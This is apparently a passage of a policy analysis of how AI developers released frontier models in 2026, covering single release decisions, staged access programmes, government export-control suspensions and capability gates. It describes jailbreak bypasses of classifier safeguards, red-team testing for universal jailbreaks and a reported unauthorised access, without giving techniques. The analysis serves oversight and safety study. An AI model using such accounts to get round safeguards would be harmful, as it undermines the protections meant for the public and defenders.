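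These legal requirements explain why a company needs a formal decision around the time of first release, but they can't explain where the practice came from, because the companies' safety frameworks are older than the laws. The laws did make the practice harder to drop, because both states require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. A company that has promised a go/no-go decision must now make one, though it would have to follow a graded procedure if it had promised that instead.

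### Early government access in the United States

The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for stages before a public launch. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm briefing by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, describes the 30 days as a review before public release and omits the stage with trusted partners.

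The designation is the binary part. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model's hacking abilities put it over a threshold, and both the tests and the threshold are classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that companies wanted to know early which of their models were likely to qualify. The administration had still not published the framework on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how close a model came to the threshold, or even which models the framework covers.

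The order states that it creates no mandatory licence. Critics doubt that companies have a choice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". They can point to June 2026, when OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request and export controls forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who sees an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. If Ball is right, American developers do face a single government decision, and they can't know in advance what evidence officials would accept. But both episodes came before officials had finished the framework, so they are weak evidence of how it works now.

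### Weights that nobody can recall

A mistaken decision to release a hosted model lasts only until somebody notices and acts, but if the developer publishes the weights, the mistake lasts as long as people keep copies and find them useful. Suppose a developer takes two months to discover a dangerous ability in a model that would be useful to attackers for two years. Shutting down a hosted version cuts the period of danger from 24 months to two. Taking down a download page hardly shortens it, since anyone who wanted the weights has probably copied them. The European Commission's power of recall is limited in the same way, because it can stop a developer from distributing the weights but can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

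A developer can't recall open weights if later evidence shows that releasing them was a mistake, so it has to be confident enough before it publishes. The last step in releasing open weights really is a yes-or-no choice, and this is the best-supported of the six causes.

The steps before the release decision can still be gradual. A developer can host a model first, watch how people use it and then decide whether to release the weights, as Stability AI intended with Stable Diffusion before the leak. It can also publish a weaker model while keeping a stronger one on its own servers. Many developers are already in roughly that position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response, and not at the frontier. Lehane also expects open models to move closer to today's frontier,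 which would raise the stakes of each decision to publish.

Irreversibility explains much less about why hosted models get a single release decision. Some of the harm they do is permanent, since a user keeps any attack code the model has written and a victim can't take back stolen data. But such harms tend to grow as more people get access, which is a better reason to start with a small release and monitor it than to decide everything at once.

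### Competition and revenue

A company that limits access has fewer customers to charge and gives its rivals time to catch up. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, it indicated that it didn't want government-approved access to become the "long-term default", and it presented the preview as the best route to broader availability within weeks.

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which the company had restricted because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Hayes and colleagues warn that even a 30-day review could hurt businesses that compete by adopting new models early. Politicians have the same concern about national competitiveness. In May 2026 President Trump rejected a draft of the executive order, which included a mandatory 90-day review, because it "could dull America's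 edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*.

This is good evidence that companies want to reach general availability quickly, but not that they want a single decision. A company in a hurry may prefer several tiers if they let it start selling sooner. Axios makes this point about Anthropic and OpenAI, which can keep dangerous abilities away from most people and still charge trusted customers for them. When Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public, classifiers sent some risky cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model. More than 200 companies and governments had already gained access to the restricted Mythos programme. Under the same terms for everyone, Anthropic would have had to delay the public launch, accept more risk or withhold those abilities from the customers most eager to pay.

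Revenue is therefore a reason both for and against a single release decision. It probably explains why OpenAI wanted its preview to last weeks rather than months. It is only a plausible explanation for the yes-or-no decision itself, and the two companies' own tiers are evidence against it.

### The cost of running several tiers

Every tier of access adds work. Somebody has to vet applicants and answer their questions, and the tier may need its own safeguards and tests of them. OpenAI has been vetting security researchers and organisations, and it built a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions for them. During the GPT-5.6 preview, it also sent customers' names to the government and waited for feedback. Anthropic was developing a formal trusted access programme when it launched Fable 5 but gave no date for it. That may mean such programmes are hard to build, though companies have other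 reasons not to announce dates. Restrictions can also block legitimate work. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers cautiously and accepted that they would divert some legitimate security work.

There is little evidence about the size of these costs. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI used 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to look for weaknesses in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would be about $2.1 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. This figure is also a poor measure of what an extra tier costs, because OpenAI would have needed much of this testing for a single public release.

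Many of the other costs are one-time. A company that has built a way to verify hospitals or banks can reuse it for its next model. Fixed costs are therefore a weak explanation for keeping a binary decision at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already run more than one tier. They matter more to developers with few staff, and they may explain why the large ones run two or three tiers rather than ten. A single decision is the better choice when the cost of another stage would outweigh the harm it prevents and the information it brings. Nobody outside these companies can say how often that happens, so this cause too is plausible but undocumented.

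### One decision with one owner

If one person approves a launch and it goes badly, everyone knows who is responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when a company widens access gradually. A company that increases its number of users by half, ten times in a row, ends up with about 58 times as many as it started with. Each manager who approved a step can truthfully say it was modest, and perhaps nobody approved the total increase.

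Companies and lawmakers clearly want someone identifiable to be responsible. OpenAI's governance framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU, where the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk. New York's original bill required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance, while the amended law requires each large developer to name three contacts. But these arrangements don't show that anyone keeps a single release decision for the sake of accountability. OpenAI's framework assigns responsibility to companies rather than individuals, and a contact named under New York's law may have had no part in the launch.

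A single signature can also leave a gap, because someone who approved a launch to a few partners may never have considered what the model would do in the hands of 100 million people. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by requiring the company, when it accepts a model's remaining risk, to write down why, including foreseeable conditions under which the reasons might no longer hold. A developer could do the same for each stage of a release and require a new signature whenever exposure had grown, say, tenfold since the last one. A release can be split into several decisions without losing accountability, provided each decision has an owner and somebody keeps track of the total exposure.

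### Promises that outsiders can check

Anyone can check whether a company has kept a promise not to sell a model. A promise to release it carefully is harder to verify, because an outsider would need to know how well the classifiers work, how the company vets its users and what its monitors miss. Developers keep much of that private, sometimes because publishing it would help attackers. A company that wants regulators or rivals to believe its promises may therefore prefer a yes-or-no commitment.

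California lawmakers used similar reasoning in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of who and what the law covers. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is and whether anyone else can verify the answer. These are sensible reasons for a yes-or-no line on which companies the law covers, but they don't require those companies to make their releases all-or-nothing.

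Developers' own thresholds vary in how easy they are to check. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some companies, including Meta, use thresholds as tripwires, where crossing one leads to an outcome such as "do not release". Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, use them to trigger safeguards. Although a tripwire looks like the firmer promise, the company still judges whether the model has crossed it, and outsiders can see only what happens afterwards. A company that promises not to release a model can also use it internally, and outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use.

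A rule can be strict and still allow some risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, a regulator rather than the manufacturer sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Outsiders could hold AI developers to a similar number if anyone knew how to measure it. For now, credibility is a good argument for simple rules, but no company has publicly said it keeps a single release decision for this reason.

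### Proposals to keep, move or add gates

Some proposals would keep a single release decision but let the government block a release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which criticizes the June export controls, notes that Anthropic has argued officials should be able to block unsafe deployments. Transformer accepts the principle but calls the government's action arbitrary and after the fact. Published criteria and a right of appeal would answer much of that criticism. A blocking power with those safeguards would also restore something like the ban that New York dropped, except that an official, rather than a court, would decide how much risk is unreasonable.

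*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. A company's duties could then apply all year, whether it was training a model, using it internally or gradually widening access. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already do this in part, since they require the company to maintain a framework and report incidents. But a well-run company can still make one very bad release, and a regulator would need some way to intervene when it does.

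OpenAI wants to add more yes-or-no decisions earlier in a model's development. Lehane calls for mandatory national rules based on models' capabilities and aimed at the few best-resourced laboratories, and for governments to agree on safety standards that determine when development should slow or stop. The company had already required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before more of its staff could use the model.

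A law could go further and let the government block training it considered too risky. It could also make a company with a much stronger model wait, say, 60 days before using that model to help build the next one.

A power to block training would still require a yes-or-no decision, but much earlier than launch. A waiting period before the company's own researchers could use a model would be closer to staged access. It would make sense if the main danger were AI speeding up AI research, which could happen before any customer uses the model. Waiting sixty days would help if evaluators could finish tests that might change the decision. Otherwise, it would only delay the same approval. Someone would also have to define "much stronger", which would add another threshold.

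Extra gates could also protect established companies, because mandatory assessments are a fixed cost that a new competitor could less easily afford than OpenAI or Anthropic. Lehane wants federal rules to avoid entrenching incumbents and would exempt start-ups and small developers. A waiting period would have the opposite effect, since it would most burden the companies with the strongest models.

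## Staged access: who gets a model first and what opens the next stage

Several times in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave a few chosen organisations access to a new model between a day and a couple of months before everyone else. In this kind of staged access, the developer chooses a group of users and sets their terms, such as which tasks they may do, how long the developer will keep their data for safety checks and whether they may pass their access on. It then gathers reports on what the users achieved, which harmless requests the safeguards blocked and whether anyone found a jailbreak. Finally, it decides whether to widen access, keep it the same or withdraw it. If it widens access, it repeats the process with the larger group.

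Developers can choose the first group because they trust it or expect its reports to be useful. In 2026 they often also wanted to give a head start to defenders, the people who find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them. A head start can make a later release safer even if the developer learns nothing and leaves the model unchanged, because a model that is good at finding flaws does less damage once defenders have fixed them.

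A developer may widen access because it has better grounds for thinking that wider use is safe, such as new evidence about the model, stronger safeguards, or repairs to the software that attackers would target. But it may also open the next stage for reasons that don't make the model safer, though they may be good ones. It may have more computing capacity, a government may have stopped objecting, or a planned date may have arrived.

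Each decision in the cycle is still a yes or no, but staging gives the developer more decisions, and mistakes in the early ones do less harm.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The partners would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and promised a public report within 90 days.

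Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its test results. Over a few weeks, the model had discovered thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic had also tested whether its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Willison (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*: the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

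Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to release other models of the same class once it had developed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try these safeguards first on a less dangerous model. Requiring such safeguards is an unusually clear condition for opening the next stage, though Anthropic didn't say how well they would have to work.

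The programme's first big expansion didn't depend on that condition. On June 2 Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for general access and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. The company gave other reasons for the expansion. The first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Few of those partners came from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models this capable within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

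The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that the model was useful to defenders, but not that it was safe in anyone else's hands. If anything, they confirm how useful it would be to an attacker. They could still justify admitting more defenders, because Anthropic only needed to be confident that the newcomers would use the model properly and keep outsiders away from it. Each newcomer first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

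The case for expansion was weaker on whether the partners could keep up with the flaws they were finding. Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying flaws, reporting them and installing fixes. Partners can find many flaws during their head start while most remain unfixed, so the number repaired would be a better measure of whether the world was getting readier for a wider release.

### The reported breach of the Mythos programme

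Anthropic's restrictions may already have failed by then. On May 8, the news site Machine Herald (2026) wrote that an unauthorised group had reportedly gained access to Mythos. The report relays another outlet's account and leaves open how much the group could do with the model, so it is weak evidence about this programme. The risk is still real for staged access in general, because a developer that vets an organisation has not vetted everyone who might get hold of its passwords.

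This risk grows as a programme expands. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 40% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. A careful developer could lower the risk from each organisation by demanding more of new partners, but even a programme limited to trustworthy organisations will probably leak if it is large enough and runs for long enough.

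A developer can at least reverse a leak from a hosted model by closing the account, so monitoring is part of the case for admitting more partners. Anthropic keeps data from use of its Mythos models for 30 days by default to check for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Fable 5 and the June suspension

Anthropic released a model of this class to the public on June 9, one week after writing that it didn't have the safeguards to do so. The public version, Fable 5, has strong safeguards. A small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

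Anthropic said on June 2 that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but deliberately imprecise, and the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had apparently decided that it could give the public most of the model's abilities without making the safeguards precise.

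The public release lasted three days. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic under export-control law to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for all its customers to be sure of complying. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of American export-control powers of this kind.

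A developer can withdraw access from some users only if it can tell them apart from the rest. The government had ordered a partial withdrawal of Fable 5, a hosted model with a very large number of users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. In practice, it had to either keep the model available to everyone or withdraw it from everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Eight of them, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

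If that is right, the report was very little evidence of extra danger from Fable 5, and withdrawing the model didn't deprive attackers of anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and a bypass that produces something harmless can be an early sign that other bypasses will produce something worse. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had other evidence or were reacting only to this report.

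Access returned in stages, starting with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On June 26 the government approved the model's return to a set of American organisations that it and Anthropic could identify. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored that model to users worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after switching it off.

Anthropic had meanwhile changed its safeguards by training a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to attribute the suspension to weakness in the old safeguards.

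According to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department's letter of June 30 lifted the controls on the basis of Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models and work with officials on how it releases future ones. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Fable 5 therefore returned conditionally, but most of the known conditions concerned the company's behaviour, and none set a level of misuse at which access would narrow again.

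### The GPT-5.6 preview

While Fable 5 was unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials had made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

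OpenAI opened the preview on June 26 to about 20 companies. Its executives couldn't share details of how the White House was deciding which customers to approve, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

OpenAI might have staged the release even without the government's request. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had found bugs in two browsers but hadn't built a complete attack on its own. OpenAI gave as one reason for a phased release that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. But the government's request explains why the first stage was so small. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had not expected officials to approve each customer or to allow only about 20.

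OpenAI also said it wanted to learn whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do normal work without too many blocks and delays. Outside experts would keep attacking the safeguards during the preview. These were sensible things to test, but OpenAI didn't say how many blocked requests would be too many or what result would make it hold the model back. It was already planning general availability "in the coming weeks".

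That came on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, and that the government had given the company a "green light" after further tests by CAISI and meetings with officials. A White House official denied giving a green light, saying no permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

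Both accounts may be accurate. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's model off the market, which would make any company take a request seriously. The tests might also have produced grounds for confidence. Axios' source described the testing and the meetings but not the results, so it is hard to know whether the results or the time and attention satisfied officials.

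### GPT-6 Astra's two sequences

OpenAI staged access to GPT-6 Astra in two ways at once. For most purposes, the first stage was very short. On September 3, OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and said that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A day later, a senior OpenAI employee wrote that the rollout had reached subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, one of the cheaper paid plans.

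OpenAI can't have learned much about misuse from one day of use by selected organisations. It had also announced the next stage before the first one produced any results. A short first stage may still have helped it catch software faults or avoid overloading its servers. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI gave paying users an extra reset of their usage allowance for each day they had to wait, which suggests that the company saw the wait as an inconvenience to them. When the wait ended, Plus subscribers could use Astra only in OpenAI's Work and Codex tools, and needed a more expensive plan to use it in the ordinary chat window.

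OpenAI was much more cautious with Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, which had just led it to place the model at its Critical threshold. It planned to give defenders access to these abilities after the initial group of testers, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Most of the wait for Astra came before September 3, while the launch was delayed for stronger safeguards. By launch, the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence and safeguards therefore affected when people got Astra mostly by delaying the whole launch.

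### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, calling it its strongest model and promoting it for finding and fixing software flaws. Two weeks earlier, it had released the previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, to everyone. Google gave Carbon first to what it called "a subset of cyber defenders" and planned to add trusted partners gradually through its Fairwind programme. According to TrustList's product listing, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), Google promised access to developers, businesses and consumers "as soon as possible" but gave no date.

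Fairwind's published terms show what a developer can ask of early users. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026), the programme has more than 650 partners and is meant for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Applicants go through a background check. Only their internal security teams may use the model, and they must log its use, protect their accounts with phishing-resistant logins and not share access. Most of these rules address the kind of leak that Anthropic reportedly suffered.

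On November 10, 13 days after the announcement, Google opened Carbon to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the plan's starting price as $100 a month in the United States. In the first stage, Google had checked who users were and what they would do with the model, but now it mainly checked whether they would pay. Payment gives a company an account it can suspend, but it is very weak evidence of whether someone is trustworthy.

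It is unclear why Google acted on November 10. It was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of new models, so it may have been waiting for results. It may also have planned a two-week head start from the beginning. The GPT-5.6 preview also lasted 13 days, but two cases are too few to show that two weeks has become standard.

### What moved each step

The table lists every opening, widening and withdrawal of access described above. The last column is a judgement based on what the companies and officials said and on the timing.

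| Date (2026) | Step | Reason or circumstances | What probably moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview opens to about 50 organisations | Exceptional hacking ability; a head start for defenders | New evidence of danger |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations join | Missing industries; rivals expected to catch up | Evidence of usefulness, and time pressure |
| June 9 | Fable 5 opens to the public, Mythos 5 to a few partners | Stronger safeguards on Fable 5 | Better safeguards |
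| June 12 | Anthropic suspends both models | Export-control order after a reported bypass | Government order |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 returns for some US organisations | Government approval | Government decision |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 opens to about 20 companies | Government request; OpenAI's own uncertainty | Government pressure |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide | New classifier; promises to the government | Government decision, helped by better safeguards |
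| July 9 | GPT-5.6 becomes generally available | More tests and meetings with officials | Government pressure easing, perhaps with new evidence |
| September 3 | Astra opens to selected organisations | OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient | Better safeguards, after a delay |
| From September 4 | Astra reaches paying customers | Announced the day before | Schedule |
| October 28 | Carbon opens to selected defenders | Defenders first, then trusted partners | Probably the model's hacking ability |
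| November 10 | Carbon opens to subscribers, developers and businesses | Promised "as soon as possible" | Unclear: schedule, government tests or both |

Companies' decisions to start small tracked confidence more closely than their decisions to expand access. Most of the restricted first releases were limited because the model was strong at hacking, or at least because the government thought it was. The seven later expansions happened for more varied reasons. Better safeguards clearly mattered for Fable 5's launch and probably helped its return. Government decisions controlled the timing of both returns and very likely of GPT-5.6's general release. Astra reached paying customers on a schedule.

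The June expansion of Glasswing is the only one with a clear public link to what users in the previous stage had found, and those findings were about how useful the model was. The companies may have had better evidence in private, such as two weeks of monitoring that turned up nothing worrying. But unless a company says beforehand what it is looking for, outsiders can't tell whether a stage produced reassuring evidence or simply ended.

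Computing capacity is the hardest influence to trace. OpenAI cited it once, when it said its planned offering of GPT-5.6 Sol on especially fast Cerebras chips would be limited to select customers "as we expand capacity". In the other cases, capacity may have affected how much people could use a model more than who could use it. When Fable 5 returned, for example, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans use only half their weekly allowance on it for the first week.

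The stages were also very uneven in size, so a release with several stages could still concentrate most of its risk in a single decision. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks. One week later, Anthropic opened Fable 5 to an audience it put in the hundreds of millions. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, since a single partner may have thousands of employees using the model, but nearly all the growth in exposure clearly came in that one step. GPT-5.6 similarly went from about 20 companies to the general public.

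Staged access looks more encouraging when the most dangerous abilities are considered separately. The public got Fable 5 two months after Mythos Preview, but in November Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it had vetted. OpenAI opened Astra's general abilities within days but held back its advanced cybersecurity work. Both companies widened access quickly where they had some confidence and slowly where they had little. A table organised by model shows this only partly.

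### Who gets protected first

Staged access gives some organisations better protection than others, and a private company usually decides which organisations get it. Axios raised the possibility that organisations with trusted access would build security products that nobody else could match.

Access also depended on location. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the June expansion went to countries friendly to the United States. It named 14 of them, none in Africa or Latin America. A hospital in Nairobi runs much of the same software as one in Stockholm and needs warnings about flaws in that software at least as much.

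Anthropic's best reply is that a head start for one organisation can protect many others. Many of the partners added in June maintain software that organisations around the world rely on, and most supply critical infrastructure to several countries. If such a vendor repairs a flaw, the hospital in Nairobi benefits without using the model itself. This is a good argument for giving vendors access first. The argument is weaker for a bank that uses the model to secure its own private systems, and a vendor's repair doesn't protect customers until they install the update.

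The same reasoning favours large firms. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and few small companies could meet a standard like that. The launch partners also included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and gained an advantage over smaller competitors. Anthropic tried to spread the benefits by donating $4 million to open-source security organisations and selling a security product built on its public models. Both help, but the donations equalled only 4% of the value of the free use it offered Glasswing participants.

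Some people left out of the first stage accepted the arrangement. Willison, an independent software developer without access to Mythos Preview, thought the security risks were credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off", though he also observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". He wasn't relying only on Anthropic's word about the risks, because he had noticed maintainers of widely used open-source software reporting a sudden rise in good AI-assisted bug reports.

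Leaving the choice of partners to the company is harder to defend. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public institutions might eventually take over work like Glasswing. Giving the choice to a government wouldn't necessarily make it fairer. In the GPT-5.6 preview, officials influenced which customers got access, and even OpenAI's executives couldn't explain how. Whoever chooses, applicants would be better off with published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal.

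Anthropic has since partly replaced invitations with applications. On October 6 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access, and moved Glasswing's members into one of those levels. Google also takes applications for Fairwind. Open applications help organisations that are too small or too remote to be among a company's contacts, provided the company has enough staff to review their applications.

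How unfair the arrangement is depends a good deal on how long it lasts. While attackers have nothing comparable, an organisation without access lacks a useful tool but faces little extra danger. Its position gets much worse if attackers can use a similar model and it still can't. In June Anthropic thought it would take many other companies 6 to 12 months to reach this level. By the end of the month, OpenAI had previewed a model it described as competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools, but it had admitted only about 200 by then.

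## Capability gates and rate limits: what each user may do

When Claude Fable 5 launched, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, gave Reuters the example of a student asking it to find security flaws in a software package, according to teiss' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*. Fable 5 refuses the request, and Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, responds instead. If a security engineer at one of Anthropic's vetted partners sends the same request to Mythos 5, that model can answer it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the result depends on who is asking.

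A request to a gated model passes through several checks. The company's system first looks up the user's account to determine which version of the model they can use and which safeguards apply. Classifiers then assess the request and the model's reply. If they flag something, the system blocks the answer or passes the request to a weaker model. If they flag nothing, the model may still refuse, because developers also train models to decline dangerous requests. Staff can later search stored records for misuse that no single request would reveal.

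Each of these checks still ends in a yes or no, and the company has to choose how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. But unlike a wrong decision about a launch, which affects everyone at once, a wrong decision about one request affects one user and one task, and the company can move the cut-off the following week.

### One model under two names

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it explained that the model's classifiers cover three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's answers. If a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it and the system tells the user. Anthropic could lift safeguards for trusted users one subject at a time. It lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Project Glasswing partners using Mythos 5, and it planned a version for selected biologists that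 would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

Passing a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it gives the student some help and less reason to look for a way around the gate. This works only while the weaker model is safe to offer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. If Anthropic replaces Opus 4.8 with a stronger model, it will have to check this again.

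Fable 5's classifiers are deliberately imprecise, so they also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests a safety margin and made it much larger than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a minor jailbreak gets past the classifier only for requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do harm. A more serious kind, the narrow harmful jailbreak, unlocks one dangerous behaviour. Anthropic classified the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June as minor.

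### How well Fable 5's gate held

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is good evidence that most people could use nearly all of the model's abilities. It is weak evidence about people in the affected fields, because the average includes many users who never ask about biology or software security. A virologist, for example, might have triggered the safeguards in most sessions.

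The figure also doesn't measure how many blocked requests were dangerous. Suppose one session in 10,000 involved someone trying to do harm, and the classifiers triggered in 5% of sessions. Even if they caught every attacker, 99.8% of the sessions they interrupted would have been harmless. A low fallback rate also doesn't mean that the classifiers caught most attackers, since a classifier that missed all of them could have the same rate.

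Tests of the gate itself give better evidence about attackers. When nobody tried to evade the safeguards, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. One of Anthropic's outside partners found that the model did not comply with any harmful single request about cyberattacks, with or without any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The classifiers therefore covered the right subjects and blocked familiar techniques, but a criminal who expects to make money from an attack will try others.

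Anthropic therefore paid outsiders to look for new jailbreaks, and in over 1,000 hours they found no universal one. If testers find such jailbreaks at a steady rate, that result cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of about three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, one person working full time would find one in about eight weeks on average. Three days after the launch, Anthropic said that all parties together had tested for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If the total was 3,000 hours, the same calculation gives about six months of full-time work for one person. That much work would hinder a lone criminal far more than a government with a team of fifty.

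The calculation also assumes that all testers are equally good. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Still, AISI's result is probably better evidence of what a skilled attacker could do than many hours of unsuccessful work by less expert testers.

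Anthropic expected people to eventually find universal jailbreaks, and it aimed to make them take enough time and effort that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. Whether the gate achieves this depends partly on how long Anthropic takes to notice a successful attack, which neither the 1,000 hours nor the 5% measures.

### Changes up to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has kept the two-name arrangement since June but changed how strict the gate is. It tightened the gate for coding before restoring Fable 5 in July, then loosened it for biology. When Fable 5 launched, most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic updated the safeguards on August 7, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company said users would notice the difference most on everyday questions,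 such as interpreting lab results or understanding symptoms.

One explanation is that most of the original blocks protected nobody and Anthropic learned to recognise them. Another is that Anthropic became willing to accept more risk. The 85% figure can't distinguish between these explanations because it counts only the requests the system diverted, not the harmful ones it let through.

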